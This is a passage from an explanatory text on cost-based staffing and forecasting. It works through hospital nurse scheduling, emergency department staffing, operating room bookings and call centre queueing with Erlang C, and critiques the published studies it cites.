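Rohan, in *Hierarchical Demand Forecasting at Walmart*, estimated inventory costs from real sales in 45 stores and 81 departments over a 12-week test. Adding up department forecasts gave a simulated cost of $6.3 million, compared with $8.1 million for splitting each store's forecast among departments by their past shares. Holding costs were the same, so the whole difference came from shortages.

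The unit costs were textbook values, $0.25 to hold a unit for a week and $1.50 for each unit short, and Rohan calls the exercise an illustration. It does not test ordering by quantile, because those costs imply a critical ratio of 0.86 over a single week, but the simulation held safety stock for a 95% service level. It also counted shortages against the forecast alone, so the safety stock added cost without preventing any shortages. A firm could repeat the simulation with its own prices, but it should charge for shortages only after the safety stock has run out.

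A firm with clear prices can get better evidence from its own records. For each past day, the truck firm can calculate what it would have paid with a booking of 100 and with a booking of 113.5. The larger booking saves 650 a day on average, but the daily saving has a standard deviation of about 2,360, because the larger booking costs 1,350 more on half of all days and saves 4,050 on a quarter of them. The firm would need about 53 days of records for the average saving to be two standard errors above zero, so a manager who judged the change after a week could easily conclude that it had failed.

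A company cannot learn from its records how people will react to a shifted forecast. Station staff may tire of overtime, hauliers may refuse more loads, and planners who notice a higher forecast may start cutting it by hand. To measure those effects, the company would have to give the shifted forecast to some stations and the ordinary one to similar stations over the same weeks, then compare what the two groups spent.

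## What happens when hospitals and call centres staff this way?

A hospital books nurses much as the truck firm books trucks. Weeks before a shift, a planner decides how many to schedule without knowing how many patients there will be. If there are too few nurses, the hospital asks people from the previous shift to work overtime, hires agency staff or lets patients wait. If there are too many, it usually has to pay them anyway. A call centre makes a similar choice, but it can seldom find extra staff within minutes, so a shortage mostly makes callers wait longer.

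Green, Savin and Savva (2013), in *Nursevendor Problem*, derive the critical ratio for nurses from two prices. Let $w$ be the regular pay for a shift and $w_e$ the cost of an overtime or agency shift. As with the warehouse's overtime, a missing nurse costs an extra $w_e-w$ and a spare one costs $w$, so the critical ratio is

$$\frac{w_e-w}{(w_e-w)+w} = 1-\frac{w}{w_e}.$$

They use a 10% premium for overtime and treat 100% as a realistic upper bound for agency nurses, which gives ratios from 0.09 to 0.50. On wages alone, a hospital should schedule enough nurses to meet demand on at most half of its shifts and pay for replacements on the rest. Most people would probably call that too few nurses. The formula assumes that a replacement is always available, that a nurse at the end of a double shift works as well as a rested one, and that everyone on the schedule comes to work.

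### Nurses who stay away from thin shifts

Green and colleagues tested the last of these assumptions in the emergency department of a large New York City hospital. Their records cover 607 day and night shifts over ten months from July 2008, with about 11 nurses typically scheduled. On average, 7.34% of scheduled nurses were absent without giving the manager enough notice to change the schedule.

The number of nurses scheduled varied for reasons largely unrelated to patients, such as union rules and late changes, so the researchers could compare well-staffed shifts with thinly staffed ones. They controlled for the day of the week, the week, holidays and the type of shift. Scheduling one more nurse lowered the average absence rate from 7.34% to 6.78%. The nurses knew the schedule in advance, and the researchers conclude that nurses were missing shifts to avoid heavy workloads.

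The evidence for this is moderate. The effect was significant at the 5% or 10% level in three versions of the analysis and just missed the 10% level in a fourth. In one version, the 95% interval for the reduction in absence from an extra nurse was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The records also don't identify which nurses were absent, so a few people could account for the whole pattern.

If the effect is real, it changes the newsvendor problem. The truck firm's booking has no influence on demand, but the hospital's schedule influences how many nurses come. Let $y$ be the number on the schedule, $\gamma(y)$ the absence rate at that number, $N$ the number who come and $T$ the number needed. This hospital paid absent nurses in full, so its expected cost is

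$$W(y) = wy + w_e\,E[\max(T-N,0)],$$

where each of the $y$ nurses comes with probability $1-\gamma(y)$. Adding nurses one at a time until the cost stops falling, as with trucks, still finds the best schedule as long as absence is not too high.

If a planner assumes a constant absence rate $\gamma$, one more nurse costs $w$ but comes to work only with probability $1-\gamma$, so the critical ratio falls to $1-w/[w_e(1-\gamma)]$.

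| Cost of a replacement, relative to regular pay | Ratio if everyone comes | Ratio with 7.34% absence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Absence therefore means the hospital has to schedule more nurses to get the same number at work, but it also makes scheduling each one less worthwhile. If overtime costs only 10% extra and absence exceeds about 9%, the cheapest schedule has nobody on it. No hospital could run that way, which suggests that the wage bill leaves out most of the cost of a shortage.

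Suppose absence depends on the schedule. With 11 nurses scheduled and 7.34% absence, 10.19 come on average. With 12 scheduled and 6.78% absence, 11.19 come. The twelfth nurse adds almost exactly one nurse to the shift instead of 0.93, because scheduling her also makes her colleagues more likely to come. At an agency price of twice regular pay, this raises the right ratio from 0.46 back to about 0.50. If the number of nurses needed has a standard deviation of two, the best staffing level rises by only a fifth of a nurse, which rounding will often hide.

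The cost estimates are small for the same reason. At this hospital's absence rate, ignoring the link raised staffing costs by 2% to 3% in the worst case. The increase was 4% to 6% when absence averaged 15%, and below 1% if absent nurses went unpaid.

The mistake is also hard to notice. A planner who assumes 7.34% absence, schedules accordingly and then observes 7.34% will think the model is right, even though a fuller schedule would have produced a lower rate. The hospital can detect the error only by varying the schedule. A shop that bases its orders on its own sales has the same problem.

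### Staffing an emergency department from its own records

Ban and Rudin (2019), in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, set nurse numbers directly from past records, without assuming a distribution for demand. Their data are patient counts every two hours from July 2008 to June 2009 in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital. They assumed one nurse for every five patients and an agency wage of 2.5 times the regular one. They fitted the methods on 16 weeks of data, tuned them on the next eight and tested them on another eight.

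Their best method weights each past period by how closely it resembles the coming one, for instance in day, hour and recent patient numbers. It then sorts the past periods from fewest to most nurses needed and adds up the weights until the total reaches the critical ratio. Suppose four past periods needed 16, 18, 20 and 23 nurses and have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The running totals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so a critical ratio of 0.714 gives 20 nurses.

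The table compares this method with others. The extra predictors are the average of past demands and the gaps between them after sorting.

| Method | Average cost | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|
| Past quantile for each day of the week | 1.523 | |
| Quantile regression | 1.326 | −13% |
| Ordinary regression plus a normal margin | 1.279 | −16% |
| Quantile regression with extra predictors and a penalty on complexity | 1.174 | −23% |
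| Weighted past periods with extra predictors | 1.156 | −24% |
| Ordinary regression plus a normal margin, with extra predictors | 12.57 | about eight times as high |

Ordinary regression with a margin captured two-thirds of the best saving, much as the simple markdown did for leased cars. The 95% intervals for these two methods overlap, so eight weeks of data do not clearly show that the newer one is better. The last row shows the risk of adding predictors carelessly, because ordinary regression did poorly there even with a penalty on complexity.

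The first row represents common practice, according to Ban and Rudin, but it seems a weak baseline. It uses one staffing level for the whole day, although patient numbers vary by the hour, so some of the saving may come simply from adjusting for the time of day. The test also set staffing only six hours ahead, let it change every two hours and allowed fractions of a nurse. Hospitals write schedules weeks ahead, and the New York nurses worked 12-hour shifts, so the method is probably more useful for deciding how many extra nurses to call in today than for planning next month's schedule.

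The target of 0.714 comes from charging 2.5 for a missing nurse and 1 for a spare one. These are the two full wages, as if the truck firm had compared 800 with 500. The extra costs are 1.5 for a missing nurse and 1 for a spare one, which give a target of 0.60. In the example with four past periods, that means 18 nurses instead of 20. If demand is normally distributed, aiming at 0.714 instead of 0.60 raises the expected cost of errors by only about 5%, and a hospital could defend the higher target as an allowance for harm to patients.

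Ban and Rudin put the largest saving at £46,555 a year, which seems too low on their own assumptions. The figure matches the difference in average cost multiplied by an hourly wage of about £14.50, but a spare nurse-hour counts as 0.29 in their units, not 1. Correcting this would make the saving 3.5 times as large.

Even the best method's errors varied by day and time. It understaffed midweek days more often than weekends, and overstaffed noon to midnight much more often than midnight to noon. A hospital could therefore meet its target on average while patients who arrive at night face most of the shortages. Checking coverage separately for each part of the day would reveal this.

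### What an operating room's bookings imply

Hospital cardiac units also have to reserve operating room time for each operation before they know how long it will take. Reserving too little time makes staff work late, and reserving too much leaves an expensive room idle. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, used 258 heart operations at one hospital to infer how the hospital weighed these costs, by the same reasoning that recovers a critical ratio from past forecasts.

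The unit reserved an average of 338 minutes per operation, but operations took an average of 367, and almost two-thirds overran. The researchers estimated a distribution of durations for each operation from facts known beforehand, such as the type of surgery, the surgeon and the patient's anaesthetic risk. They then calculated which quantile of that distribution each reservation represented. On average, the hospital behaved as if an idle minute cost about 60% more than a minute of overrun, which implies a critical ratio of about 0.38.

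That is odd, because other research they cite estimates that overruns cost 75% more than idle time. The hospital may have cared most about costs it could see, or it may not have known how long the operations would take. Earlier studies had found that surgeons underestimated operating times, and if this unit's forecasts were 20% too low, the same reservations imply that an overrun cost about twice as much as idle time.

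A researcher can't tell from reservations alone whether a scheduler considers idle time worse than overruns or underestimates how long operations take. Suppose an operation takes 360 minutes on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 60, and the hospital reserves 342. If the scheduler knows the distribution, the reservation covers 38% of such operations, which is optimal only if a minute of idle time counts 1.6 times as much as a minute of overrun. If the scheduler thinks the average is 316 minutes, they expect the same reservation to cover two-thirds of operations, which is optimal only if a minute of overrun counts twice as much as a minute of idle time.

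Some evidence suggests poor forecasting. Operations that combined several procedures overran 75% of the time, against about 60% for the others, which looks like overconfidence about hard cases. Emergencies overran less often than planned operations, 54% against 64%. Surgeons have a reason to understate the length of a planned operation so that it fits into their allotted time, but an urgent case gets a room anyway. When Olivares and colleagues fixed the costs at the published ratio and estimated the forecast error instead, they found that forecasts were about 15% too short, with almost no error for emergencies.

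If that is right, the hospital needs better estimates of duration before it argues about costs. The researchers warn against applying their figures elsewhere. This unit had one operating room for 11.5 hours a day, and the same surgeon seldom did two operations in a row, so an overrun rarely delayed another patient. An overrun would cost more in a busier operating room.

### Costs that have no price

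Green and colleagues cite research linking heavy nurse workloads to medical errors and delays, and Olivares and colleagues cite research linking unpredictable hours to nurses leaving their jobs. Neither cost appears on an invoice, but a planner who leaves them out is treating them as zero.

One common solution is to account for the harm of understaffing when defining demand. California and the Australian state of Victoria set minimum numbers of nurses by law, and both nurse studies above start from a fixed number of patients per nurse. Wages then determine how much of that requirement to cover in advance. This works if a replacement can always come. With a ratio of 0.50, the schedule falls short on half of shifts, and the ward is below its own safety standard on any of those shifts when no replacement comes.

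A planner can allow for this by putting a value on the harm. Suppose regular pay is 30 an hour, an agency nurse costs 60 an hour, and the harm from going an hour without a nurse is valued at 300. If agency nurses are always available, the ratio is 1 − 30/60 = 0.50. If they are never available, the harm replaces the agency price and the ratio is 1 − 30/300 = 0.90. If they are available four times out of five, the average cost of a gap is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 108, and the ratio is 0.72. The right ratio is higher still if agency nurses, like last-minute trucks, are hardest to find on the busiest days.

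The value of 300 is a guess, but the schedule is not very sensitive to it. With no agency nurses, a value of 150 gives a ratio of 0.80 and a value of 600 gives 0.95. If the ward needs 11 nurses on average with a standard deviation of two, the best staffing levels at those ratios are 12.7 and 14.3 nurses, so quadrupling the value of harm adds fewer than two nurses.

Clinicians may find it easier to run the calculation backwards, from a staffing target to the implied harm of a shortage. A manager who insists on enough nurses 95% of the time is valuing the harm from each missing nurse-hour at 20 times a nurse's hourly pay. People who can't put a price on that harm can often say whether this figure is too high or too low. Inferring the value from past schedules is riskier because, as the operating-room study shows, a bad forecast can easily look like a preference.

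Exhaustion is harder to include because its costs fall on later shifts, while the newsvendor formula treats each shift separately. A rough correction is to add the later cost to the overtime rate. Suppose overtime costs 1.5 times regular pay, and every ten overtime shifts lead to one extra absence that someone must also cover on overtime. Each overtime shift then costs about 1.65 times regular pay, and the critical ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.39. A hospital could estimate how much overtime increases absence from its own records, although it would have to separate tiredness from the other reasons why absence rises in busy periods.

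### Why a call centre needs a queueing rule

When nearly all of a call centre's agents are busy, a small increase in calls makes everyone wait much longer. The cost of a shortage is therefore not proportional to the number of missing agents, so it is not enough to convert a quantile of calls into agents the way the truck firm converts parcels into trucks.

Suppose 600 calls arrive per hour and each takes three minutes. That is 30 hours of talking per hour, so 30 agents would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. Call centres usually calculate how many more agents they need with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random at a known average rate and that nobody hangs up. A common target is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Under Erlang C, meeting that target here takes at least 35 agents.

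The next table keeps 35 agents and changes the number of calls by 10%.

| Calls per hour | Answered within 20 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | 96% | 2 seconds |
| 600 | 84% | 10 seconds |
| 660 | 48% | 58 seconds |

The extra calls do far more damage than the missing calls do good. At 700 calls an hour, the agents would never catch up.

Square-root staffing is a quick approximation to this calculation. If $a$ is the average number of busy agents, 30 in this case, the centre needs about

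$$N = a + \beta\sqrt{a}$$

agents, where $\beta$ is larger for a stricter target. The five extra agents here correspond to $\beta = 0.91$. With four times as many calls, $a$ is 120 and the margin only doubles to 10, for a total of 130 agents. The share of callers who have to wait at all is then 27%, about the same as the 28% in the smaller centre. As with the pooled depots, random variation grows with the square root of size.

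The margin in this rule covers the random timing of calls around a known average, but not errors in the forecast of that average, which tend to grow in proportion to the centre's size. A large call centre therefore has a thin margin against forecast error, its main risk. With 130 agents for 120 agents' worth of work, the queue grows without limit if calls are 9% above forecast, whereas the smaller centre can absorb almost 17%.

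To allow for both kinds of uncertainty, the planner can run the queueing formula for each possible call rate and average the results. Suppose the rate will be 540, 600 or 660 calls an hour with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. With 35 agents, an average of 3.6 callers are waiting at any moment, compared with 1.7 if the rate is certain to be 600. If an agent costs 25 an hour and the centre values an hour of callers' waiting at 50, the best number of agents is 37. A planner who treats 600 as certain would choose 36. The value of waiting time is another invented price, but 37 agents is best for any value from about 31 to 56, and a value of 90 raises the best number only to 38.

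When a company outsources its calls, the contract often sets a target, such as answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, and a financial penalty for missing it. Bastianin and colleagues quote research finding that some managers aim above such targets to reduce the risk of a penalty.

### Do the rankings of call forecasts change?

Bastianin and colleagues tested 14 forecasting models and combinations of them on daily calls to an Italian energy company. They used Erlang C and the 80% target to convert each forecast into a number of agents, then compared it with the number the actual calls required. Their hypothetical manager earned or lost money under the stepped bonus scheme described earlier, which penalises moderate understaffing more than moderate overstaffing.

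The table shows four of the models, forecasting one day ahead. The benchmark repeats the number of calls from the same day of the previous week. The last column shows how much the manager would pay to use the model instead of that benchmark over a test of 351 days.

| Model | Root mean squared error, benchmark = 100 | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, a standard seasonal model | 55.9 | €1,517 |
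| SARMAX-GARCH, a seasonal model with changing variance | 56.9 | €1,687 |
| ARMAX-GARCH, a simpler model with changing variance | 58.5 | €1,545 |
| Poisson, a model for counts | 76.4 | €912 |

The Airline model has the smallest squared error but ranks third financially, behind two models that also estimate how variable the calls will be. The five weakest models rank the same on both measures. A manager who chose by squared error would have given up €170 in almost a year, or about 50 cents a day. A formal test at the 90% level found no significant difference in squared error between the Airline and SARMAX-GARCH models.

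Changing the loss function without the bonus scheme gave a similar result. The best model stayed the same over a wide range of weights on under- and over-forecasts. The main exception was a model that performed worst one day ahead. But when under-forecasts were weighted slightly more, it was the best individual model over horizons of one to 28 days. A manager who forecasts for both hiring and tomorrow's shifts may therefore want a different model for each.

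The money figures measure the manager's pay under an invented contract, not the call centre's costs, and that contract penalises some serious shortages lightly. The Italian centre received about 31,000 calls a day over 14 hours. If calls lasted three minutes each and arrived evenly, they would keep 112 agents busy, and meeting the 80% target would take about 119. The penalty for scheduling 8% too few is €2.50, but that would leave 109 agents, and under the study's queueing model the queue would grow all day.

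The study also used ordinary point forecasts in the queueing formula, with no margin for forecast error. It therefore compares ways of predicting calls and does not test whether staffing to a high quantile would have lowered costs. Unequal costs barely changed the ranking of the models, but they could have substantially changed the best number of agents for any one model.
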